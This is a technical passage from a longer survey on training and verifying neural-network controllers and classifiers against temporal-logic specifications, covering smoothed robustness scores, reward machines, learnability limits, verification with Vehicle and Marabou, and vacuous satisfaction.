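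Suppose a recorder samples one drive every 5 seconds:

| Time in seconds | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to obstacle, d | 5 | 4 | 2.5 | 3 | 6 |
| Margin, d − 2 | 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 4 |
| Distance to goal, g | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| Margin, 1 − g | −5 | −3 | −2 | −0.5 | 0.6 |

"Always more than 2 metres from the obstacle" scores 0.5, the lowest margin in its row. "Eventually within 1 metre of the goal" scores 0.6, the highest in its row. The whole requirement scores the lower of the two, 0.5, so the vehicle would still have met the requirement if every distance had been up to half a metre worse. The score covers only the sampled moments, so the vehicle may have passed much closer to the obstacle than 2.5 metres between 10 and 15 seconds.

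As an example of "until", suppose the vehicle must stay below 2 metres per second until it is past the obstacle. At the five moments, its speed is under the limit by 0.5, 0.8 and 0.3, then over it by 1 and 2. It is 3, 1.5 and 0.5 metres short of the obstacle, then 0.7 and 2 metres past it. Excess speed and distance short of the obstacle count as negative. Each moment's score is the lower of the distance past the obstacle and the smallest speed margin up to and including that moment. The scores are −3, −1.5, −0.5, −1 and −2, and the drive gets the highest of these, −0.5, which is a violation. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) uses a slightly different rule, in which the vehicle need not still be slow at the moment it gets past. The fourth moment then scores the lower of 0.7 and 0.3, so the same drive scores +0.3. A person who reads "slow until past"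 cannot tell from the notation which rule the trainer used. The example also compares metres with metres per second, so a change of units can change which part of the formula sets the score.

### Smoothing the minimum

The exact score provides little information for training. In the table, moving the vehicle 0.1 metres further from the obstacle at 10 seconds raises the score by 0.1. Small changes to the other nine distances don't change it, because the score is a minimum and a minimum is not shadow-lifting. Once the obstacle margin passes 0.6, the gradient depends only on the goal distance at 20 seconds.

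Leung and colleagues offer two smooth replacements for the minimum of the margins xᵢ, each with a sharpness β:

- log-sum-exp: −(1/β) log Σ exp(−βxᵢ)
- weighted average: Σ xᵢ exp(−βxᵢ) ÷ Σ exp(−βxᵢ)

Applied to the obstacle margins at β = 2, they give:

| Minimum | Value | Gradient at 0 s | 5 s | 10 s | 15 s | 20 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Log-sum-exp | 0.32 | 0.005 | 0.03 | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.001 |
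| Weighted average | 0.70 | −0.02 | −0.06 | 0.98 | 0.10 | −0.004 |

Log-sum-exp spreads the gradient over the two close moments and keeps it positive everywhere. The weighted average has negative gradients at the safest moments, so it slightly rewards the vehicle for being nearer to the obstacle at 5 seconds.

As with "and" and "or" in Quantitative Linear Logic, log-sum-exp is conservative for "always" but can score a failure as a success for "eventually". If the vehicle had stopped 1.1 metres from the goal, its best margin would be −0.1, but the smooth maximum at β = 2 would be +0.09, so training would treat the drive as having reached the goal.

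Leung and colleagues also propose replacing "always" with a weighted sum of the margins, which gives every moment a fixed share of the gradient. This produced smoother paths in their planning example, but it also changes the requirement, because the sum can be positive even when one margin is negative. If the margin at 10 seconds were −0.5, inside the forbidden zone, the average over the drive would still be 1.9.

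### Backpropagating through the drive

Suppose engineers have a differentiable model of how the vehicle responds to steering and acceleration. The trainer picks a starting state, the network outputs an action, the model computes the next state, and this repeats until the drive ends. The trainer then computes the smoothed robustness and uses the chain rule to work out how it depends on the distances, how each distance depends on the actions before it, and how those actions depend on the weights. In the example, the distance at 10 seconds depends on the actions at 0 and 5 seconds, so training corrects those actions.

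Leung and colleagues made this practical with stlcg, a software tool they first presented in 2020. It represents any STL robustness formula as a computation graph, the structure that deep-learning software uses for networks, so the same software can differentiate both. Computation time grows in proportion to the trajectory's length for "always" and "eventually", and at most with its square for "until". In one demonstration without a network, gradient descent directly adjusts a point robot's path, starting from a straight line that violates the formula, until the path spends five time steps in each of two boxes and avoids a circle.

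Meng and Fan (2023), in *Signal Temporal Logic Neural Predictive Control*, trained a network this way. Their loss is the average, over 50,000 sampled starting states, of

max(0, 0.5 − smoothed robustness)

A drive that scores 0.5 or more adds nothing to the loss, so training concentrates on the starting states where the controller does badly. The network plans 10 to 25 steps ahead, carries out the first action, then plans again.

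Replanning creates a problem with deadlines. If the vehicle must reach the goal within 20 seconds and its controller evaluates the formula from scratch at every step, the vehicle always has 20 seconds left and never has to arrive. Meng and Fan solve this by adding timers to the state and writing the requirement in terms of the timers.

They tested the controller on six simulated tasks and measured the share of short stretches of driving, one starting at each step, that satisfied the formula. On the traffic task, with stop signs, traffic lights and a car in front, it reached 95.7 per cent. Several details of the training mattered a good deal there:

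- With the smoothing at sharpness 1, the figure was 54.2 per cent. At 10 it was 94.6 per cent, and at 100 it was 95.7. Over 20 steps, log-sum-exp at sharpness 1 can miss the true minimum or maximum by as much as 3, which is probably why the controller learned the wrong thing.
- When training stopped rewarding a drive as soon as its score reached 0, and not 0.5, the figure was 78.8 per cent. The margin seems to absorb errors from smoothing and from unfamiliar starting states.
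- With only 200 starting states, the controller satisfied the formula in 80.0 per cent of training cases but 66.3 per cent of new ones. With 50,000, the two figures were equal.

The controller did worse when the environment differed from the one it was trained in. In a task where a ship must follow the centre of a river, Meng and Fan moved one obstacle off the centreline and enlarged another. The network alone stayed safe in 6 per cent of runs, compared with 100 per cent when they added a backup. The backup takes over when the predicted trajectory violates the formula. It tries many first moves, lets the network continue from each, and picks the result with the best score or, failing that, one that at least meets the safety constraints. Most of the safety in this test therefore came from outside the network, as it did with Li and colleagues' hot-dog robots.

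Some formulas are hard for a single network to handle because the best trajectory changes abruptly with the starting state. In *Clustering-based Recurrent Neural Network Controller synthesis under Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Serizawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025) give the example of a vehicle whose best route passes to the right of an obstacle when the vehicle starts at an angle of 0 or 30 degrees, and to the left when it starts at 60. A network that averages the two routes steers towards the obstacle. They first compute good trajectories for many starting states and group the similar ones. They then train one controller for each group and a classifier that picks the controller at the start. Each controller is a recurrent network, which keeps a summary of earlier inputs, because the right action can depend on what the vehicle has already done.

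The approach relies on useful gradients from the model. In *TGPO*, Meng, Chen and Fan (2025) tried the 2023 method on a simulated four-legged robot with 29 state variables, and it did not work at all. They think it failed because the simulator's approximate gradients did not match the robot's true dynamics, which are not differentiable.

### Robustness as a reward

Reinforcement learning needs no model of the vehicle. The obvious reward is the robustness score at the end of the drive, but it arrives only once, after hundreds of decisions. It also depends on the whole history, while standard algorithms make the Markov assumption that the current state contains everything relevant to the next state and reward.

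Ikemoto and Ushio (2022), in *Deep reinforcement learning under signal temporal logic constraints using Lagrangian relaxation*, give a small example where the current position is not enough to choose the right action. A point moves along a line and must visit both the interval from −2.5 to 0 and the interval from 0 to 2.5 within every 3 time steps. It is now at 1.5. If its last positions were −0.5, 0.5 and 1.0, it must turn back at once. If they were −1.5, −2.5 and −0.5, it can stay where it is because it was just on the negative side. A policy given only the current position has to choose the same action in both cases.

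One remedy is to include the recent past in the state. The formula determines how much of the past is needed, because the time windows of nested operators add up. For instance, checking "at every moment from 0 to 7 minutes, visit A within 3 minutes" requires 10 minutes of history. But the number of states grows exponentially with the length of the history. A system with m states has m^τ histories of length τ (Venkataraman, Aksaray and Seiler, 2020, *Tractable Reinforcement Learning of Signal Temporal Logic Objectives*), so 100 positions and four time steps give 100 million states.

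One method replaces the history of the robot's positions with one flag for each timed part of the formula. For "visit A within 3 steps", the flag is set to 1 when the robot is in A and then counts down to 0. For "stay in A for 3 steps", the flag counts up while the robot is in A and resets to 0 when it leaves. With 100 positions and two flags of four values each, there are 1,600 states. The method covers only formulas with limited nesting.

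Rewards raise another difficulty, because reinforcement learning adds them up while "always" takes a minimum over time steps. In 2016, Derya Aksaray and colleagues proposed approximating the minimum with log-sum-exp and then dropping the logarithm, which leaves a reward of −exp(−β) at each step where the inner formula holds and −1 where it fails. For large β, this amounts to counting violations. Ikemoto and Ushio justify dropping the logarithm on the grounds that it is an increasing function. That argument works for a single run, but not for an average over random runs. Suppose one policy breaks the rule at ten steps in a tenth of its runs, and another breaks it at one step in half of its runs. The first satisfies the formula in 90 per cent of its runs and the second in 50 per cent. But the first averages 1 violation per run and the second 0.5, so the summed reward is higher for the second.

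### Automata and reward machines

Software can translate a formula in linear temporal logic (LTL) into an automaton, whose current stage serves as a memory of what has happened so far. For "reach A, then B, never C", four stages are enough. The automaton starts in "nothing reached yet", moves to "A reached" when the robot enters A, and moves to "done" when the robot then enters B. Visiting B before A changes nothing. Entering C at any stage, including "done", moves the automaton to "failed", which it never leaves.

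A reward machine is an automaton of this kind that also gives a reward at each transition. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a set of stages, a starting stage, a rule for changing stage and a rule for the reward. The learner treats the pair (robot's state, current stage) as a single state. The reward depends only on this pair and the next move, so the Markov assumption holds again and any standard algorithm applies. In the example, the machine could give a reward of 1 on reaching "done" for the first time. It could also give a reward for reaching A, so that the learner gets feedback sooner.

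The four stages have no clock, so they cannot express a deadline. Two recent methods for STL deal with time differently.

Meng and colleagues' method, temporal grounded policy optimization (TGPO), replaces each "eventually" with a specific time. For the requirement "reach A within 160 steps and reach B within 160 steps", a high-level search might propose a schedule with A at step 35 and B at step 120. The policy receives the schedule as an input, along with the time and a record of its progress, and learns to follow it. The search uses the policy's value estimate, which predicts how much reward a schedule will bring, to focus on promising schedules.

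The tests of TGPO covered five simulated systems, with ten formulas each. TGPO succeeded in 86.46 per cent of cases on a quadrotor drone and 61.57 per cent on a four-legged robot, where most of the other methods stayed below 10 per cent. Its lead was small on a point moving in a plane, at 87.53 per cent against 84.11 per cent for a method that stores past states. The comparison favoured the other methods, which had ten attempts from each starting state and kept the one with the best robustness, while TGPO had one.

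In the experiments on the simple system, most of the success came from rewards added to the robustness score. With the robustness score as the only reward, 11.73 per cent of runs succeeded. A penalty for entering forbidden regions raised this to 46.85 per cent, and a further reward for being close to the next appointment raised it to 84.59 per cent. The full method reached 88.99 per cent. Engineers chose the weights of these extra rewards by hand, and the penalty differs between systems. Avoiding hand-tuned rewards was a main reason for using formulas, so TGPO gives up part of that advantage. The formula is still used to set the appointments and evaluate the result.

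Meng and colleagues call the method more interpretable, partly because a map of the learner's value estimates shows which schedules it rates as workable. For a task with two targets, the map has two good regions, one for each order of visiting them. The chosen schedule gives a forecast of the order and timing of the visits, which the formula alone does not. Nobody has tested how well people predict the robot's path from such a map.

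TGPO handles neither "or" nor requirements of the form "always, eventually". Bozkurt and colleagues designed their reward machines to cover all of STL by adding a clock to the automaton. For example, if the robot must return to the centre within 30 steps of every visit to a target, each visit starts a new timer, so the machine keeps a list of running timers and the stage each has reached. The list has a fixed capacity (50 entries in their experiments), and the machine treats any obligation that does not fit as failed.

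In their scheme, the machine gives a small reward r at every step spent in an accepting stage, such as "done", and multiplies later rewards by 1 − r. With r = 0.1, the rewards are 0.1, 0.09, 0.081 and so on, which add up to 1. In other stages it gives no reward and multiplies later rewards by 1 − r², so waiting reduces the total only slightly. Bozkurt and colleagues show that a policy with an expected total of exactly 1 satisfies the formula with probability 1. This result has limited use because a single step outside the accepting stages brings the total below 1. On the task above, a robot that starts away from A and B can never reach a total of 1.

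The experiments used five simulated environments, including a pole on a cart, several robot arms and a robotic hand. The controller had to reach one region and then another while staying within safe limits. Both versions of the method soon satisfied the formula in every test run. The comparison methods learned from robustness rewards and either received past observations or used a recurrent network. They did worse in four environments and about as well in the fifth. When the formula also required a return to the centre within 30 steps of each visit, they fell much further behind, while controllers trained with reward machines still satisfied the formula in all or nearly all runs. The comparison methods differed from the reward machines in both memory and reward, so the experiment does not show which made the difference.

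### What a learner can guarantee

All these results are experimental. A stronger result would guarantee, before training, that a certain number of trials is enough. The usual form of this guarantee is "probably approximately correct" (PAC). For any ε and δ, the learner must, with probability at least 1 − δ, find a policy whose chance of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best possible. The number of trials may depend on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the unknown probabilities in the environment.

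*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that such a guarantee exists for an LTL formula if and only if a fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether the formula holds. Neither "eventually reach the goal" nor "always avoid the obstacle" meets this condition. Alur and colleagues independently proved that no such guarantee exists for these two kinds of requirement.

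A small example gives the reason. A robot stands at a gate with two buttons. One opens the gate and the other locks it for good, but each press works only with probability p, and otherwise nothing happens. The task is to get through eventually. A robot that keeps pressing the correct button succeeds with certainty, and one that keeps pressing the wrong button never does. If nothing happened during training, the learner can only guess. With p = 0.001, the chance that 1,000 presses all do nothing is 37 per cent. With p at one in a million, it is 99.9 per cent. To succeed with probability 1 − δ, the learner needs at least

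log(2δ) ÷ log(1 − p)

presses. For δ = 0.1 that is about 1,600 at p = 0.001 and 1.6 million at one in a million. Since nobody tells the learner p, no number fixed in advance is enough. Yang and colleagues also ran several existing algorithms on this problem, and the number of samples they needed climbed steeply as p fell.

Ordinary discounted rewards avoid the problem because they give little weight to the distant future. If p is tiny, both buttons earn almost nothing in the period that counts, so a wrong guess loses almost no reward. But discounted rewards can't fully replace the formula. Alur and colleagues proved that no discounted reward machine has the right best policy for "eventually reach the goal" in every environment. Suppose one door opens at once with probability 0.9 and otherwise locks for good, while a queue always gets through but takes 100 steps on average. The formula favours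 the queue. With a reward of 1 on arrival and a discount of 0.99 per step, the door is worth about 0.9 and the queue about 0.5. A discount closer to 1 corrects this case, but the error returns if the queue is long enough.

Alur and colleagues show that long-run average rewards preserve the best policy for both "reach" and "avoid" requirements. These rewards can fail to do so for "reach b again and again" if the same reward machine has to work in every environment. A run satisfies this formula even if its visits to b are rare, as long as they never stop, but its average reward can be lower than that of a policy that sometimes fails.

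Bozkurt and colleagues' reward scheme has the same weakness as other discounted rewards. At r = 0.1, its discount while waiting is 0.99, and the learner also picks the door. At r = 0.01, the discount is 0.9999, and the learner picks the queue. A small enough r would work in any one environment, but the learner isn't given that value. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) describes a family of LTL methods as having a best policy that matches the formula only in a limit of their settings that no training run reaches.

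Researchers have responded to the impossibility result in several ways. Some assume more about the environment. For example, if engineers know that every possible event has a probability of at least 0.01, they can limit the number of button presses needed. Any algorithm with a PAC guarantee for all of LTL, such as the one in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023), must relax some condition of the theorem, whether by making an assumption of this kind or by counting trials differently. Another approach is to run the algorithm for a fixed time and then report a bound on how far its policy might be from the best. In the worst case the bound is 1, which is uninformative. Others redefine the temporal operators with discounting, so that later success counts for less. This makes learning easier, but the policy is then trained on a different requirement from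 the one people read in the formula.

The simplest response is to use bounded time windows, which are built into STL. If the vehicle makes two decisions per second, we know after 40 decisions whether it reached the goal within 20 seconds. At the gate with p = 0.001, even the correct button opens it within 40 presses only 4 per cent of the time, so a wrong guess lowers the chance of success by at most 4 percentage points. The designer has to choose the deadline, and if it is 20 seconds, an arrival after 21 seconds counts as a failure. The guarantee for bounded formulas also assumes finite numbers of states and actions. The vehicle's position and speed vary continuously and its policy is a neural network, so a deadline removes the obstacle of unbounded time but doesn't provide a guarantee for the trained controller.

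## Does the trained network satisfy the specification, and what does satisfying it leave out?

How often a trained network satisfies its formula depends heavily on which check researchers use. When Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues trained image classifiers on a formula, some networks scored about 95 per cent on one check and zero on another.

The weakest check is to sample a random input from the region around each test case and count how often the network obeys the formula there. A better check is to attack the network, using the same kind of gradient search as in training to look for a counterexample in each region. The share of test cases for which the search finds none is the attack-tested satisfaction. The strictest check uses a verifier, and the share of test cases for which it proves the formula is the verified satisfaction.

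Testing with attacks can overestimate how often the network satisfies the specification, because the search can miss violations, just as it can in training. A proof rules out every possible attack, so on the same cases the verified rate can never be higher than the attack-tested rate. The verified rate can be too low, because a case counts as unverified if the verifier runs out of time before proving or refuting the formula, even if the formula holds there.

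### One formula from training to proof

The natural procedure is to write the specification, train on it, run the verifier, and train again if the verifier finds a counterexample. Researchers call this cycle continuous verification. It goes wrong if the training and the proof use different versions of the formula, which can easily happen because the tools take different input formats and engineers usually write the formula out again for each. To prevent this, *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2024) presents a programming language of the same name in which the engineer writes the specification once. A compiler turns it into a loss for training, queries for the verifier Marabou, and a statement for the proof assistant Agda, where engineers can combine it with a proof about the rest of the system.

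Their example is a car on a straight road 6 metres wide, in a cross-wind. At each time step, a network receives the current and previous readings of the car's sideways position and changes its sideways velocity. The claim about the whole system is that if the wind speed never changes by more than 1 per step, and the sensor is never wrong by more than 0.25 metres, the car never leaves the road. The network's share of this is a single formula. With s for the current reading and s₀ for the previous one, whenever both lie between −3.25 and 3.25,

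−1.25 < f(s, s₀) + 2s − s₀ < 1.25

In the model, the car's next position is twice its current position, minus its previous position, plus the network's output, plus any change in the wind. Using readings in place of true positions adds an error of at most 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. The next position is therefore less than 1.25 + 0.75 + 1 = 3 metres from the centre, so the car is still on the road. A car on the road produces a reading within 3.25 metres, so the same argument applies at every later step.

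The network receives readings rescaled from metres to lie between 0 and 1, so the bound of −3.25 metres becomes 0.09375 in Marabou's queries. Vehicle makes this conversion and turns any counterexample back into metres. Marabou gets two queries, one for each side of the inequality, and the formula holds if neither has a solution. Vehicle also stores a fingerprint of the verified network. If someone retrains the network, the fingerprint no longer matches and the Agda proof stops working until the verifier has run again.

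The proof depends on several assumptions. Agda accepts the verifier's result without checking it. The proof treats the network's arithmetic as exact, while real networks round their numbers. If the wind changes by 1.5 in one step, the theorem no longer applies. Vehicle also rejects many formulas that an engineer might want, because Marabou accepts only linear constraints. Still, Daggitt and colleagues verified a trained controller this way, so the cycle can be completed, at least for what they call a toy scenario.

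### How often the proof succeeds

Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues used Vehicle and Marabou to measure success rates. They trained classifiers on handwritten digits (MNIST), pictures of clothes and shoes (Fashion-MNIST), and their own photographs of dice. For each combination of formula and logic, they trained five networks from different random seeds. They attacked the networks on the whole test set and ran Marabou on a fixed random sample of it, with a limit of 30 seconds per case. Because verification scales badly, they used tiny networks, with two convolutional layers of 4 and 8 channels. Even so, verification took almost nine days of computing, compared with less than four for training.

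One formula requires the correct digit to keep the highest score even if every pixel changes by up to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The figures below are average percentages.

| Logic used in training | Correct labels | Random inputs | Attack with own loss | Attack with QLL's loss | Verified | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (data only) | 97.6 | 94.0 | n/a | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gödel | 97.5 | 95.3 | 94.7 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
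| STL-style, ν = 5 | 97.7 | 85.0 | 68.5 | 8.2 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| DL2 | 97.1 | 84.5 | 70.4 | 23.1 | 10.4 | 26.4 |
| QLL, p = 5 | 96.1 | 95.9 | 67.7 | 67.8 | 46.0 | 30.0 |

Of these logics, Gödel logic does best on the usual attack test and Quantitative Linear Logic (QLL) does worst. The order reverses under verification, where the verifier found a counterexample for nearly every image given to the Gödel networks and proved the formula for almost half of the images given to the QLL networks.

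In the Gödel row, an attack using Gödel's own loss found no violation in 94.7 per cent of cases, hardly fewer than random guessing did. Like DL2's loss, Gödel's is flat once the rule holds, which leaves the search without a gradient. The same search with QLL's loss found violations in almost every case. Training used the search with Gödel's loss, so it probably saw few violations, which may explain why the network was about as fragile as one trained on data alone. A logic whose loss produces a weak attack therefore gets an inflated score when researchers use it to test its own networks. Attacking every network with the same loss removes this bias, but a failed attack still doesn't prove that a network satisfies the specification.

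For QLL, the verifier left 30 per cent of cases undecided, so the formula could hold for 46 to 76 per cent of the sample. The attack found counterexamples for about 32 per cent of the full test set, which makes the top of that range unlikely. At half the radius, the verified share was 88.2 per cent for QLL, 38.6 per cent for DL2 and still zero for Gödel logic.

The results vary a great deal between seeds. QLL's 46.0 per cent has a standard deviation of 23.2 points. DL2's 10.4 per cent has one of 21.6, which with five networks is possible only if one reached about 49 per cent and the other four were close to zero. So DL2 can match the average QLL network, but it did so in only one of five attempts here. Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues also did not tune the weighting of data against formula for each logic, so the results may not show any logic at its best. In an earlier paper, *Comparing Differentiable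 Logics for Learning Systems*, Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2023) tried 15 weights for each logic and warned that a poorly chosen weight can reverse the ranking.

A simpler formula, which requires only that the correct digit's score stay above a fixed threshold, helps to separate the causes. It contains no connectives such as "and" or "or", so STL-style logic and QLL give the same loss. QLL's lead over STL-style logic therefore depends on formulas with connectives. With the simpler formula, both reached 93.4 per cent verified at a radius of 0.1, with no case refuted, while DL2 reached 24.2 per cent. The only difference is that DL2's loss stops at 0 once the rule holds, so this alone can prevent most of the cases from being verified.

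That lead was largest on a rule for Fashion-MNIST, which requires a garment's correct label to score higher than every footwear label, and a footwear item's correct label to score higher than every garment label. Under attacks that used each logic's own loss, the networks appeared to satisfy the rule in at least 99 per cent of cases, whichever logic they were trained with. The verifier proved the rule for 31.0 per cent of cases with DL2, at most 28.4 per cent with STL-style logic, and 97.4 per cent with QLL at hardness p = 1. With QLL at p = 5, it proved 87.2 per cent. Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues give the p = 1 figure in their introduction but use p = 5 in their table of selected results. The share of correct labels fell from 87.4 per cent with data alone to 84.4 per cent at p = 1 and 85.2 per cent at p = 5.

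Every logic did poorly on the dice. The formula required the network to report exactly one of each pair of opposite faces, even under tiny changes to the photograph. QLL did best, with 14.7 per cent verified. DL2 and the fuzzy logics reached between 2.9 and 5.9 per cent, below the 6.2 per cent for networks trained without the formula. The test set held only 68 photographs, so 14.7 per cent is about ten of them, and the weaker logics differ by only one or two. A looser formula, "never report both of two opposite faces", was far easier, perhaps partly because a network can satisfy it by reporting neither face. The best QLL setting reached 82.9 per cent and the best STL-style setting 82.4, a difference well within the spread between seeds.

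### A controller for a gliding drone

In control, a formula usually covers a whole range of situations, not just those close to recorded ones. Flinkow and colleagues trained a separate small-drone controller on each of four rules, then attacked the trained controllers. The last column gives the DL2 controller's typical error as a share of the output range. The controller trained on data alone had a typical error of 3 per cent.

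| Rule | Data only | DL2 | Fuzzy logics | Error with DL2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far above the path: pitch down | 34.4 | 98.4 | 98.4 | 5.5 |
| Close to the path, at a suitable angle: moderate output | 0 | 95.3 | 82.8 to 85.9 | 8.6 |
| Just above the path, fast, pitching down quickly: pitch up | 0 | 95.3 | 92.2 | 10.2 |
| Close to the path: output changes only slowly with input | 0 | 71.9 | 93.8 | 15.4 |

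The improvement is large for every rule, and so is the loss of accuracy that comes with it. But these figures come from testing with attacks, and all of them are consistent with a sample of 64 cases.

A companion study, *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2025), varied the distance in each rule to find the smallest at which the verifier Marabou could prove that some of these controllers satisfy the rule. Training had used 2 metres for the rule "far above the path, pitch down", but Marabou could prove it only from 30 metres upwards for the DL2 controller, 27 for the one trained with Gödel logic, and 46 for one trained on data alone. The recorded flights span about 46 metres of height, so a rule that starts to apply at 27 metres is of no practical use, as Kessler and colleagues acknowledge. For the opposite rule, "far below the path,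 pitch up", the distance was 42 metres for every controller, whether or not it had been trained on the rule.

Some of the shortfall may come from the boxes used in training, which only approximate "above the path", while Marabou checked the exact condition. Results also conflict on the rule about pitching up when fast and just above the path. Flinkow and colleagues' data-only controller broke this rule on every sample, but it was provable for all of Kessler and colleagues' controllers, including their data-only one. The difference may be due to the much smaller size of Kessler and colleagues' data-only network.

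Kessler and colleagues wanted to prove that, from any starting state, the drone eventually comes close to the path and stays there, but neither of their tools could express this. Marabou cannot handle the equations of flight, and CORA, which computes the states that a moving system can reach, cannot handle unlimited time. The rules about single decisions are a weak substitute, because a drone that always pitches towards the path can still overshoot it repeatedly. The researchers used CORA to check a 20-second flight in which only the starting height varied, between 1.43 and 4.29 metres. The drone was guaranteed to end within 2 metres of the path with a controller trained to resist small input changes, but not with the data-only controller.

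### Satisfied because nothing happened

A correct proof that a network satisfies its specification doesn't guarantee that the network is safe. Suppose a self-driving vehicle has the rule "whenever a pedestrian is detected, brake". If its detector never detects anybody, the vehicle can run people over without ever breaking the rule. This is called vacuous satisfaction, and it happens because logic counts "if A then B" as true whenever A is false.

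Training can push a network in this direction, through the shortcut that *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* illustrated with ravens. Suppose the network has confidence a = 0.3 that there is a pedestrian and c = 0.1 in braking. Under the same fuzzy rule, 1 − a + ac, the gradient has size 0.9 for lowering a and 0.3 for raising c, so the push towards missing the pedestrian is three times as strong as the push towards braking. Restricting the search region to inputs that meet the condition would remove the shortcut, but this isn't possible for camera images, because nobody can write "contains a pedestrian" as bounds on pixels.

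A misprint can also make a rule impossible to break. In the printed definitions of the drone's rules, "moving fast" means a forward velocity of at most −0.3 metres per second, but the listed range for forward velocity is 0.97 to 3.49. No input in that range meets the condition, so every controller would satisfy the rule as printed, and a verifier would report success. The definition appears to name the wrong velocity component, since Kessler and colleagues use the other one. The experiments cannot have used the printed version, because the data-only controller failed the rule every time.

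In reinforcement learning, the policy can influence whether the condition ever comes true. Bacchiani (2026), in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, illustrates this with a small grid world where an agent must cross a frozen lake:

F goal ∧ G ¬hole ∧ G (act → F reset)

The agent must reach the goal and avoid the holes. If it enters a square marked "act", it must later visit one marked "reset". Two routes reach the goal in eight moves. One passes through "act" and then "reset", and the other avoids "act". Both satisfy the formula with certainty and earn the same reward, but the second route never triggers the reset clause.

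Bacchiani's test for this is to make the clause harder and see whether the run still passes. If "reset" were impossible, the last part of the formula would become G ¬act, "never enter act". The route that avoids "act" still satisfies the harder formula, so the reset clause was idle there. The other route now fails, so it needed the clause. The vacuity of a clause for a given policy is then

V = 1 − P(the run needs the clause, given that the run satisfies the formula)

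V may be high only because the environment leaves no other way to succeed, so Bacchiani also computes the lowest V that any policy could have while still satisfying the formula with a chosen probability. On the frozen lake that minimum is zero, because the route through "reset" exists, so a policy with V = 1 complies in the empty way even though it could have done otherwise. Sometimes the designer would want empty compliance, as with the rule "if you enter the danger zone, leave within five seconds", where never entering is the best result.

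Bacchiani proves that deleting a clause, training again and comparing the policies can mislead about whether the clause mattered. If the reward depends only on satisfying the formula, both routes across the lake receive the maximum reward with or without the reset clause. The learner may choose either route in either case, so a difference between the two policies may only reflect how it chose between equally rewarded routes, and the lack of a difference does not show that the clause was irrelevant.

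### When the words in the formula mean something else

A detector that never fires is easier to catch than one that responds to the wrong thing but still leads to the right decision. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) describes a car that learns from camera images under the rule "if there is a pedestrian or a red light, stop". The training data record only whether the car should stop, so the network has to work out which images contain a pedestrian and which a red light. It can label every pedestrian as a red light without making a wrong decision, which the paper calls a reasoning shortcut. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) points out that even a training set containing every possible image would not rule this out, because the rule requires the same action for a pedestrian as for a red light.

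The mistake becomes apparent when the rule changes. Suppose that in an emergency the car may pass a red light if there are no pedestrians on the road. The network labels the pedestrians as a red light and detects no pedestrians, so the car drives into them.

A proof about such a system has the same problem. A verifier can prove that the car always stops when its "pedestrian" output is on, but not that the output is on when there is a person in the road, because the formula doesn't cover what is actually in the road. This also limits what we can conclude from the image results above. The formulas for digits and shoes concern small changes to pictures that a person has already labelled. Researchers can write these formulas, but Daggitt and colleagues accept that Vehicle does not easily apply to vision or language because correct behaviour there is so hard to define.

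### What the formula leaves free

Even when every term in its formula means what it should, a network can satisfy the formula and still behave badly, as the yard vehicle did when it hit the fence. The car in the cross-wind can also behave badly, although its proof is complete. In steady wind with a perfect sensor, the formula lets the network choose any next position within 1.25 metres of the centre. The car may therefore jump between 1.2 metres left and 1.2 metres right of the centre at every time step, which would keep it on the road but make it unacceptable to passengers.

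A network trained on data would be unlikely to drive like that, but optimisation doesn't favour the sensible way of meeting a formula over an easier one. For example, a network that ignores the image and always gives the same answer perfectly satisfies the requirement that a classifier's output change by at most 0.05 when each pixel changes by up to 0.3. When Flinkow and colleagues trained on this formula in 2025, satisfaction, as tested by attacks, rose from 0.5 per cent to about 92 per cent with both DL2 and a fuzzy logic. The share of correctly labelled digits fell from 99.3 per cent to 97.0 with DL2, but to 86.3 with the fuzzy logic. Two networks with the same score on the formula can thus differ widely in accuracy on the original task. Of the drone's rules, the fourth, which also requires a steady output, reduced accuracy the most.

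### Repairs

A vacuity check such as Bacchiani's should be routine, since it would reveal both the blind detector and the misprinted velocity. It cannot reveal the mislabelled pedestrians, because in that case the condition is often true, the car brakes each time, and the clause appears to work as intended.

Another repair is to add a liveness requirement, which is a requirement that something good eventually happens. For example, "eventually reach the goal" rules out a vehicle that stays safe by never moving. But the frozen-lake formula already contains such a clause, and the reset rule is still never triggered on one of the routes. The designer could also require the agent to enter "act" at some point, but in the pedestrian case this would make the vehicle seek out people to brake for. It makes more sense to test the vehicle in a simulator with pedestrians placed in its way, and to write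 the rule about their true positions, which the simulator records. The result then applies to real streets only as far as the simulator resembles them.

The data loss is the most useful safeguard in practice. It directly penalizes a constant classifier and a blind detector, provided that the labels cover what matters. Labels for "stop" and "go" do not identify pedestrians, so someone has to label the pedestrians as well. Marconato and colleagues review remedies that need less labelling, including training on several tasks at once so that a shortcut that works for one fails for another. They conclude that finding an effective remedy without extensive labelling is still an open problem. Fitting the data can also conflict with satisfying the formula, as the drone's accuracy shows, and the data help least in the rare situations that led the engineer to write the formula.

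## Can training make a network easier to verify?

Two networks can resist attacks about equally well, yet a verifier may prove robustness far more often for one than for the other. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) trained one architecture to classify handwritten digits, using several methods. The label had to stay correct when every pixel changed by up to 0.1. After adversarial training, which uses the worst inputs that a search can find, the network kept the right label under attack for 98.97 per cent of test images. The verifier, given 1,000 seconds per image, did not prove robustness for any of the first ten. After one form of certified training, the network withstood attacks on 98.58 per cent of images, and the verifier proved robustness for 98.52 per cent.

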